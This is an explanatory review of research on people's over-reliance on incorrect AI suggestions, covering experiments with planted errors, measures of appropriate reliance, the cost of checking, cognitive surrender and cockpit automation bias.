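# Over-reliance on incorrect AI suggestions: acceptance, speed and the quality of people's reasoning

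## How a person decides with an AI suggestion

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's suggestions more than their reliability and the user's own knowledge justify. It can occur wherever software proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, such as when a radiologist reads a mammogram alongside a suggested category or a buyer sees that a program rates a used car as overpriced. Researchers in medicine and human-computer interaction study such decisions mostly through experiments. They give people some correct and some incorrect suggestions, and often compare the results with those of people working without AI.

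### One case

A social network user sees a post that vilifies a religious minority and urges readers to drive its members out of town. She wants to report it as illegal. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, her report should include a substantiated explanation. The form lists provisions of German criminal law, and she must pick one and write her reasons. Section 130, on hate speech, and section 111, on public incitement to crime, both look plausible, but section 130 is the right one for this post. The case follows the design of an experiment by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*.

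Without AI help, she reads the post, goes down the list, compares the two candidate provisions and chooses one. With AI help, the form opens with one provision already highlighted and a short rationale beside it. She may still form her own view first, check the rationale against the post, or accept the highlighted provision and go straight to the text box. Accepting it without checking saves her the comparison and does no harm if the highlighted provision is section 130, but it results in a misfiled report if it is section 111. The screen looks much the same in both cases, and the rationale for the wrong section can cite real words from the post.

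### Four outcomes

The suggestion is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion right** | Right decision | Under-reliance: a good suggestion goes to waste |
| **Suggestion wrong** | Over-reliance: the person adopts the error | The person catches the error |

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong suggestion gives the right one. The reporting form has more than two, so our user could reject section 111 and still choose another wrong provision, catching the error without correcting it.

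A single accuracy figure adds up cells that can move in opposite directions. Suppose users file 100 posts, and the AI is right on 80 of them. (All the numbers in this table are invented.)

| | Right decisions, unaided | Right decisions, with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 80 posts where the AI is right | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| 20 posts where the AI is wrong | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
| All 100 posts | 68 | 78 |

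Average accuracy rises by ten points, even though accuracy halves on posts where the AI's suggestion is wrong. Whether the average rises depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of right suggestions, average accuracy changes by *p* × 20 points minus (1 − *p*) × 30 points. The change is zero when the AI is right on 60 posts in 100. At 50 in 100, the AI's help lowers average accuracy by five points, although users respond to each kind of suggestion exactly as before.

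Real data show a similar pattern, though less clearly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right on three-quarters of the listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, with an explanation for each. The first group decided correctly 61.8% of the time and the second 66.9%. The second group accepted more of the right suggestions (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (35.4% against 43.8%). The evidence for the drop in rejections is weaker than for the gain in acceptance, because a test across all four groups in the experiment did not detect the drop, though a pooled comparison of people with and without the separate verdicts did. No group worked without the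 AI, so the figures measure the effect of the richer display but not how much the AI itself contributed. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiography students' readings before and after they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points where the AI was right and fell by 9.6 where it was wrong, for an overall gain of 4.4.

Some of the errors in the over-reliance cell would have happened anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran a diagnostic assistant through 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors, and hid its output in some of them. When the assistant was wrong and visible, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of cases. When it was wrong and hidden, they made the same error in 38.8%. At most, then, about 17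 points of that 55.8% look like the work of the suggestion, and even this difference was statistically inconclusive. (The assistant's maker is among the authors' affiliations.)

For this reason Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, count reliance on AI as over-reliance only when it makes people less accurate than they are unaided. Many experimenters instead ask each participant for a first answer before revealing the suggestion. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step method in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Because the first answer can also be right or wrong, the four outcomes become eight, and the formal measures of reliance are based on those eight.

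### Forms of help

The highlighted provision with a rationale is one of several designs. Here is what the user would see under each if the AI favoured the wrong section.

| Form of help | Proposed answer shown? | On the reporting form |
|---|---|---|
| Bare suggestion | Yes | Section 111 highlighted, nothing more |
| Explained suggestion | Yes | Section 111 highlighted, with a rationale for it |
| Explanation without a verdict | No | Passages of the post and legal points that bear on the choice |
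| Evaluative AI | No | Arguments for and against section 111, section 130 and other candidates |

Many papers call an AI suggestion that comes with an explanation "conventional explainable AI", or XAI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) sums up its logic as "recommend and defend". The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI in 2023. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), he objects to recommendations because a system that opens with its own answer doesn't fit well with how people decide, which is by narrowing down the options and looking for points for and against those that remain.

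The forms are less distinct than the table suggests. Kornowicz asked people to estimate how likely it was that a given person earned more than the median income. One group received evidence for and against, with no estimate from the AI. The evaluative group received the same evidence but had to click a button to see it. This was the only difference between the two designs, because there were only two possible answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)* includes a version that gives reasons why the AI's answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong. This version belongs with the explained suggestions, despite its resemblance to the evaluative form, because the answer stays on the screen. Help that leaves out the verdict can still favor one answer. In the evaluative version of the reporting form, Sekwenz and colleagues built in errors by giving the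 wrong provision the stronger supporting arguments.

*AI Knows Best? (2025)*, an experiment with tutors and lay participants, can separate the effect of an AI's suggestion from the effect of its explanation because one group saw only the AI's label. Another group had no AI, and three groups saw the label with reasoning, with highlighted text, or with both. Without the label-only group, a difference between people who saw an explained suggestion and people who worked unaided could come from either the suggestion or the explanation.

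### Two senses of "explanation-only"

The phrase "explanation-only" is ambiguous because writers use it for two of these forms. In the strict sense, the user sees an explanation but no proposed answer. Gajos and Mamykina used it this way in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), where people making decisions about nutrition read a statement such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" and drew their own conclusion. Le and colleagues did the same in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), where participants saw the evidence behind the AI's prediction of a house price but not the prediction itself.

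In the loose sense, "explanation-only" describes a system that proposes one answer and explains it, with no other support such as arguments for the alternatives. The reporting form with its highlighted section and rationale fits this sense but not the strict one. A reader who misses the difference could credit explained suggestions with results that came from hiding the answer. From here on, "explanation without a verdict" refers to the strict sense and "explained suggestion" to the loose one, whatever label the original paper used.

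### Choice, time and written reasons

When our user submits her report, experimenters can score her choice, her time and her written reasons. They compare the provision she picked with a correct answer fixed in advance, and they measure how long she took. Trained raters grade the justification she wrote in the text box against a rubric, for instance on whether it covers the elements of the offence.

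Acceptance, speed and quality of reasoning cannot substitute for one another as measures. A user may correctly pick section 130 but write only that the post is disgusting. Another may accept the AI's suggestion of section 111 and defend it with well-chosen quotations. Raters who grade coverage and depth could reasonably score the second text higher, even though the report is filed under the wrong section. Sekwenz and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, choices differed sharply between two forms of help, but the written reasons showed no reliable difference.

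An AI suggestion can also improve accuracy without saving time. In the simulated consultations of Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses contained the correct one in 62.3% of cases without the assistant and 74.6% with it, but consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer on average because the doctors had more to read and more questions to ask. Some study designs also limit the time savings that can be measured. Mishra and colleagues made everyone look at each car for at least 20 seconds, which is a sensible guard against careless clicking but means the study can't show whether anyone would have decided faster than that.

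Written reasons for a decision also differ from a description of how someone made it. Kornowicz asked participants afterwards to describe in their own words how they had decided. Their answers are evidence about the process, but unlike the text in a legal report, they do not have to justify a particular decision to anyone.

### Planted errors

If an AI is wrong on two cases in a hundred, a participant who works through 16 cases will probably see no errors, and the experimenter will learn nothing about over-reliance. Most researchers therefore arrange for errors to occur. Some invent the suggestions, and Raees and Papangelis counted simulated AI in about a third of the studies they reviewed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all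 correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Other studies use real AI output but select which cases to show. Mishra and colleagues ran a commercial language model on their car listings, then picked three correct verdicts for every incorrect one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, the simulated system made errors on only one class of images. Participants who had its help got about a third of their classifications wrong on that class, compared with 4% for participants who worked unaided. Sekwenz and colleagues gave each assisted participant one correct and one incorrect suggestion, and varied how far the incorrectly suggested provision was from the correct one.

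When experimenters plant the errors, every group sees the same ones and the correct answers are known. But the error rate is then far higher than that of most tools people would choose to use, which matters most for claims about overall harm. The invented users described earlier lose 30 points of accuracy when the suggestion is wrong. If 30 suggestions in 100 are wrong, they make nine fewer correct decisions. If two in 100 are wrong, they lose less than one. Sánchez says the mammography experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

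The loss per error need not stay at 30 points, because people respond to the error rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on a task worth 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. These participants learned which attempts had failed, but someone who never discovers that section 111 was wrong has no reason to become wary. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews older research on automation, which similarly found that operators watch highly reliable systems less closely and catch more failures when reliability is lower. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found a related pattern,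 in which data labelers missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rarer.

A laboratory study with many planted errors may therefore overstate how often wrong suggestions do damage and understate how readily people accept each one. The second claim is an inference from similar tasks. Accepting wrong suggestions more readily would not change the total much for the invented users. If they caught neither of the two errors in 100, they would still lose only 1.2 correct decisions. In a service that handles millions of reports, that rate would mean many misfiled posts.

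Whether people catch an AI's error also depends on how large the error is. In *EduPanel (2026)*, experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Users will therefore seem more alert in experiments with obvious planted errors than in experiments with subtle ones.

Studies that use a system's own mistakes avoid the artificiality of invented ones, but the error rate can still be high. Jain and colleagues took this approach in a fact-checking task, concentrating on the 280 sentences about which the model was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of those, compared with 87.7% of the full set. Evidence from tools in daily use is scarcer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop (2020)* examined a child-welfare hotline whose risk-scoring tool had displayed some miscalculated scores. The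 call workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly off. They also had other information about the family, much more than a participant has when judging a fictional post with one highlighted provision.

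## Over-reliance, and why saved time and missed errors go together

Researchers define over-reliance in two ways, and the same decision can count as over-reliance under one definition but not the other. The first, used in the table of four outcomes and in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), is based only on the outcome, so accepting any wrong suggestion counts. The second depends on whether accepting the suggestion was reasonable beforehand, given the AI's record, the person's own ability and any signs of a mistake in the case.

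### An adviser that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the AI behind the reporting form picks the right provision for 99 posts in 100, while the user alone would get 90 right. If she accepts every suggestion, she misfiles 10 posts in 1,000. All 10 count as over-reliance under the outcome definition, even though she would have misfiled 100 working alone.

She might try to do better by overriding the AI whenever she disagrees with it. Assume that the form offers only two provisions and that her mistakes are independent of the AI's. They will then disagree on 108 posts in 1,000, and the AI will be right on 99 of those. Overriding it each time would fix 9 errors and add 99. So accepting a wrong answer doesn't show that someone relied too much on the AI.

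Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, trace a similar example, in which the machine is 99% reliable and the human is right half the time, to earlier research on automation. They add that if the machine's errors are random, with no visible pattern, people should always follow whichever of the two is better on average. If some errors are systematic, people can learn to spot them and should judge case by case. For example, a user who had noticed that the AI always picks section 111 when a post contains a command would be relying on it too much if she accepted section 111 for such a post, however accurate the AI was overall.

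The outcome definition can also miss unreasonable reliance. Someone who is right 90% of the time alone makes a mistake by deferring to an adviser that is right 55% of the time, even when the adviser happens to be right.

### Measures that use a first answer

Most experimenters can't observe what was reasonable, but the two-step method lets them record each person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues base two measures on that answer. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

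**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = wrong first answers corrected after a right suggestion ÷ all wrong first answers that met a right suggestion

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = right first answers kept after a wrong suggestion ÷ all right first answers that met a wrong suggestion

In this example, the invented users who filed 100 posts now answer once before they see the suggestion, and the form again has only two provisions.

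| First answer | Suggestion | Posts | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

Their relative AI reliance is 16/24, or 67%, and their relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 50%. Under the outcome definition, they over-relied on 14 of the 20 wrong suggestions, but in 8 of those cases they had already made the same mistake.

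Simpler measures lose this information. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Here it is 22/36, or 61%, and it would be the same if all 22 switches had been improvements. For numerical estimates, researchers use the "weight of advice", which measures how far people move towards the AI's figure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that both measures describe how much people rely on AI, but not whether they should.

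In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw suggestions without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. Schemmer and colleagues read the first figure as severe under-reliance, but they had chosen the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. These participants were right 55.5% of the time before seeing any advice, so following the AI throughout would have lowered their accuracy to 50%. Keeping their own answers did them little harm, and without feedback or information on the AI's accuracy, they had no good way to know whether it was a mistake.

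Both measures were higher in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where one group saw the AI's verdict only when it contradicted their own. That group kept a right first answer in 84% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it (Schemmer's relative self-reliance) and changed a wrong one in 59% of the cases where the AI rightly contradicted it (relative AI reliance).

Researchers have not agreed on terms for these measures. When a person drops a wrong answer for a right suggestion, Schemmer and colleagues count it as correct AI reliance, but under a rival scheme known as technology dominance it is "beneficial over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis found little research on which view is valid across fields. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. The user whose form opens with a provision already highlighted may never form her own view, and then neither ratio can measure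 what she did.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in earlier research. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But when researchers sort the errors by outcome, most are wrong suggestions that people accepted, a sign that they should follow it less. Both findings hold for the invented users, who get 78 posts right where the AI gets 80 and make 14 of their 22 errors by accepting wrong suggestions.

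Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare it with the level of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and maximises expected payoff. A person over-relies if their level is above the rational one and under-relies if it is below.

The invented users initially disagreed with the AI on 36 posts and then followed it on 22 of them, so their reliance level is 61%. If the posts contain enough clues to tell every right suggestion from every wrong one, a rational user follows the AI on the 24 posts where it is right, a level of 67%. If the posts contain no clues, a rational user follows it on all 36, because it is right on two-thirds of them. The invented users under-rely in both cases, even though they switched from a right answer to a wrong one on half of the 12 posts where the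 AI was wrong.

People are bad at choosing when to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues separate this from how often people follow it by imagining a person who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but in the best cases.

| How the 36 disagreements are settled | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Rational user | 36 |
| Follows the AI on 22 posts, chosen perfectly | 34 |
| The invented users | 22 |
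| Always follows the AI | 24 |

The framework expresses each loss as a share of the gap between the rational user and the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here that gap is 36 − 24 = 12. The *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely, is (36 − 34)/12, or 17%. The *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong posts, is (34 − 22)/12, or 100%.

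Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no improvement, which Bansal and colleagues had attributed to over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than a rational user would, but this reduced their performance very little. Almost all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The benchmark is demanding because the main calculation treats the outcome of each case as something a perfect observer could have known. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together, which assumes the observer knows less.

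If that result holds more widely, telling people to trust AI less would not help much, because many of the additional suggestions they rejected would be correct.

### One checking habit for right and wrong suggestions

Poor discrimination also explains why faster decisions and missed errors go together. A person who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones before checking them has to treat both the same way. If she checks little, she saves time on the right ones but also accepts the wrong ones.

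Let the AI be right with probability *p*. Someone who accepts every suggestion is then right with probability *p*. Now suppose that a check corrects a wrong suggestion with probability *d* and spoils a right one with probability *f*, since people sometimes talk themselves out of a good answer. With checking, accuracy is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*. Subtracting *p* gives the gain from checking:

gain = (1 − *p*)*d* − *pf*

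Take a check that lasts 60 seconds, corrects 60% of wrong suggestions and spoils 3% of right ones. (These values are illustrative and come from no experiment.)

| AI is right | Gain in accuracy per check | A right decision must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0.159 | about 380 seconds |
| 90% | 0.033 | about 1,800 seconds |
| 95% | 0.0015 | 40,000 seconds |
| 99% | −0.024 | no value is enough |

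The last column divides the 60 seconds each check takes by the gain. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the user needs about 30 checks to gain one right decision, so checking is worthwhile only if a right decision is worth half an hour of her time. Above about 95%, checking makes her less accurate even if it takes no time, because she introduces more errors than she corrects. The example of the 99% adviser was similar, but here the user examines each case.

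When 90% of suggestions are right, a user who skips the checks on 100 of them saves 100 minutes. Checking the 90 right suggestions would have taken 90 of those minutes and turned about three correct decisions into wrong ones. Checking the ten wrong suggestions would have taken the other ten minutes and corrected six decisions. She would gladly check only the wrong suggestions, but she can't tell which ones they are without checking.

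The same holds for people who check some of the time. Someone who checks a randomly chosen half of the suggestions spends 30 seconds per suggestion on average and catches 30% of the errors. Each time she lowers the share she checks by another ten percentage points, she saves six seconds per suggestion and misses another 6% of the errors. If two groups differ only in how often they check, the faster group will miss more errors, even though its members reason just as well about the suggestions they do check.

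*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to supervising AI programmers, likewise describes reviewers who skim an agent's code changes as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. In its account, shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It cites an experiment in which participants engaged more with the AI's output when checking took less effort or errors mattered more. Explanations could make checking easier, but they could also make a wrong suggestion more convincing.

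The calculation assumes that the user knows how often the AI is right, but she can only learn that by checking. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models the best moments to inspect an AI agent's work on a long task, makes the related point that as agents make fewer errors, checks do less to catch mistakes and more to keep people's trust in line with the agent's real performance. The calculation also counts only what a right decision is worth to the person who does the checking. The user of the reporting form spends her own minute, while a misfiled report mostly harms other people, such as the moderators and the minority the post attacks, so a habit of not checking may be reasonable for her but bad for the service.

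### The same habit in experiments

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, came close to observing a single checking habit directly. In spring 2023 they asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, a language model now long out of date. The first four comparisons were easy for the model, but the fifth involved a car whose cargo space it tended to get wrong.

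People with the language model took an estimated 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 for those using ordinary search. On the four easy tasks, they were about as accurate (95% against 92%). On the fifth, 47% of them chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. Of the 51 people with the language model, 30 asked only one question on that task. The model gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to question it. Everyone who asked four or more questions got accurate answers and chose correctly, but they had broken the problem into parts from the beginning.

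In a second experiment with 120 people, 19 people in the group without warnings asked the AI for the whole comparison in one question on both the second task, where its answer was right, and the third, where it was wrong. Only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either task. All 19 were right on the second task and wrong on the third. When the tool coloured its less certain figures red, people followed up far more often on the task where the AI erred, and accuracy there rose from 26% to between 53% and 58%. The colouring let people spend their extra time where it was needed, contrary to the simple model's assumption that they can't.

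The problem persists with newer AI. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had 917 people answer questions about news and history videos, some of them with a Gemini 3 Flash assistant that could process the videos. For one group, the assistant worked normally for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third without warning. The obvious way to check was to watch the part of the video that contained the answer.

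For the longer videos, people with the normal assistant were right 93% of the time if they had watched the relevant part and 85% if they hadn't. With the deceptive assistant, they were right about 81% and 20% of the time. Skipping that part was thus associated with a drop of 8 points when the assistant was right and about 60 when it was wrong. People chose whether to watch, so some of the difference may reflect how careful they were in general. But after two rounds of good answers, they had no obvious reason to change their habits in the third, when 60% of the answers about long videos came from people who hadn't watched the relevant part. The normal assistant made people about 10% faster on short videos and 25% faster on long ones.

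Most people can tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the medical research, reports that wrong advice often lowered performance, but studies also found that clinicians agreed with it less often than with right advice. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, used-car buyers accepted roughly 70% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones.

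### Decision time on right and wrong suggestions

In studies that time correct and incorrect AI suggestions separately, people take a little longer over the incorrect ones, which suggests they have some idea which suggestions are wrong.

In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025) asked 45 eye doctors to grade 120 photographs of the back of the eye. At least a week later, the doctors graded the same photographs with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong on 30% of them. They took an average of 10.8 seconds per photograph without suggestions, 8.5 seconds with a correct suggestion and 9.3 seconds with a wrong one. In *World of ScoreCraft*, sleep technologists labelling overnight recordings spent 0.3 seconds longer on wrong recommendations than on correct ones for standard recordings, and 0.1 seconds longer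 for recordings that patients had set up themselves.

The glaucoma study only partly supports the link between speed and missed errors. The doctors were faster even when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but their accuracy on those photographs was not detectably lower than without AI, when it was already low at 48%. They were also seeing the photographs for the second time, so practice may explain some of the saved time and may have hidden some of the harm. The difference between trainees and specialists fits the link better. Trainees saved more than two seconds per photograph, and specialists saved about one. Trainees were right 67% of the time when the AI was right and 42% when it was wrong, compared with 62% and 53% for specialists.

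The extra time people spend on wrong suggestions may come from disagreeing with them rather than checking them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. They took about half as long to make the second choice when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed. People who know their subject disagree with wrong suggestions more often than with right ones, so wrong suggestions will slow them down on average even if they never look for errors.

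*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) measured how far people revised their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Those who took longer after seeing it were more likely to move towards a new answer, partly because moving the slider takes time, so a long pause doesn't mean that a person is resisting the advice. Someone who accepts a suggestion in two seconds probably hasn't checked it, but someone who takes ten seconds could be checking it carefully, struggling to decide or just changing their answer.

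AI help doesn't always save time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), it made people about 26 seconds faster on difficult tasks and no faster on easy ones, although they expected to save more time. So people who skip checks to save time on easy tasks may not save any.

### Cognitive surrender and reasonable deference

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents as the ball's price,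 but the correct answer is 5 cents.

Participants could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale in both cases.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access to the AI opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles, and their averages include the rest. When they opened it, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

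In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, people solved 47% of puzzles when they had unlimited time and 33% under the limit. Among people who used the chat at least twice, those with unlimited time solved 80% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those under the limit solved 71% and 12%. People under the limit therefore did much better when the AI was right than people with unlimited time did without AI. The time limit did not make people open the chat more often, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable change in how selectively people followed it. They counted unfinished puzzles as wrong, which accounts for part of the drop in accuracy under the limit.

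In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chat's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). So they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chat. Still, they solved only 46% of the puzzles when the AI was wrong, well below the 64% the same group solved without AI. Because participants received rewards and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

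Higher stakes also partly reduced the harm from wrong advice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), an experiment with 863 people. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 17 points without stakes and 11 points with them. Without stakes, it also cut "I don't know" answers from 32% to 2%, and raising the stakes made no detectable difference to that drop.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to AI were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% without it. Their confidence did not fall reliably as they met more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people were equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. Møller and colleagues did not find that AI raised confidence, but their participants stayed just as confident with the deceptive assistant, at about 4.5 on a five-point scale. People who feel sure of an answer have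 little reason to check it, so unchanged confidence may help over-reliance persist.

Shaw and Nave contrast surrender with "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over a defined part of a task and keeps control of the rest. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that generative AI harms students' learning, and uses the same distinction to explain why calculators did not do the same harm. A student with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which is about software development, calls offloading a rational choice and adds that surrender can be deliberate too.

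These terms describe how someone reaches an answer, not whether they were right to reach it that way. The user with the 99% adviser surrenders in Shaw and Nave's sense if she accepts every suggestion unread, but she is also being reasonable. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where the system is statistically better. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, went further, concluding from the same results that the danger lay in deference to AI.

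The experiments can't show how much of the deference was unreasonable, because Shaw and Nave inferred scrutiny from people's answers instead of observing it. When people consulted a wrong AI, Shaw and Nave counted them as surrendering if they gave its answer and as offloading if they rejected it and solved the puzzle. By that count, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. Someone who worked through the puzzle, fell for the tempting answer and then saw that the AI gave the same one would count as surrendering. This must have happened fairly often, since people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong and the planted errors were the answers the puzzles tempt people to give. The measure also leaves out anyone who copied a right answer without reading the question. Shaw and Nave expect people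 who surrender to write shorter justifications, but the puzzles asked only for an answer, so the results cover choices and confidence but not written reasons.

Participants also had little chance to discover that the AI was wrong half the time. In the first two experiments they got no feedback on their accuracy during the task, and anyone who had found ChatGPT reliable elsewhere had reason to expect the same here. Following the AI also did not lower their accuracy on average. If the AI was right and wrong equally often, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles in the first experiment, five percentage points more than people without it.

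The third experiment is better evidence of unreasonable deference. People with feedback could see the AI's mistakes and had money at stake, yet when the AI gave them a wrong answer, they still used it 58% of the time. But if they opened the chat about as often as people in the earlier experiments, each would have seen only one or two wrong answers in the whole session, which is little evidence for judging the AI's reliability.

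## Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and to discount, or never look for, information that contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in research on aircraft cockpits. Pilots have gauges and maps next to the computer's messages, so researchers can see whether they follow the computer even when better evidence contradicts it. Shaw and Nave's participants had only their own reasoning to check the chatbot's answer against.

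### Cockpit aids

By the 1990s, onboard computers had taken over much of the work of navigating, choosing fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In 1992, Mosier and two colleagues used a flight simulation in which the automated monitor indicated severe damage to one engine while the traditional gauges pointed to the other. The crew had to decide which engine to shut down. In *Automation*, her report to NASA on five later studies, Skitka modeled one of her own experiments on this dilemma.

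In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated scenarios in which they could make automation bias errors. The researchers traced these errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, pilots relied on the computer's message instead of checking for themselves.

Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows an automated aid's wrong instruction or recommendation without checking it against other available information, or despite signs that it is wrong. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it.

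The user of the reporting form makes an error of commission if she accepts section 111 without comparing it with section 130. An error of omission can occur only when people rely on a tool to alert them to problems. If the form also marked threatening passages in the post, overlooking a threat because the form hadn't marked it would be an error of omission. Most of the experiments described so far could detect only errors of commission, because the AI always proposed an answer.

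### Errors with and without an aid

Skitka wanted to know whether people would miss the same events without an aid. She gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flight simulator, in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. She told these students that the monitor could fail in both ways but the map and gauges were always accurate.

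Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but her average implies 59%. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the monitor's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The monitor still helped overall. Over all 100 events, students got 88.7 right with the monitor and 83.7 without it. On the 88 events it handled properly, the monitor raised the share of correct responses from 82% to 94%. If students had behaved the same way whatever the failure rate, the monitor would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20 events in 100, by the break-even formula used earlier for the reporting form.

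These errors are harder to defend as reasonable deference, because the students had instruments that they knew were always right, whereas the user with the 99% adviser had nothing better to consult. Checking did take some effort, since the joystick task needed constant attention and a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds.

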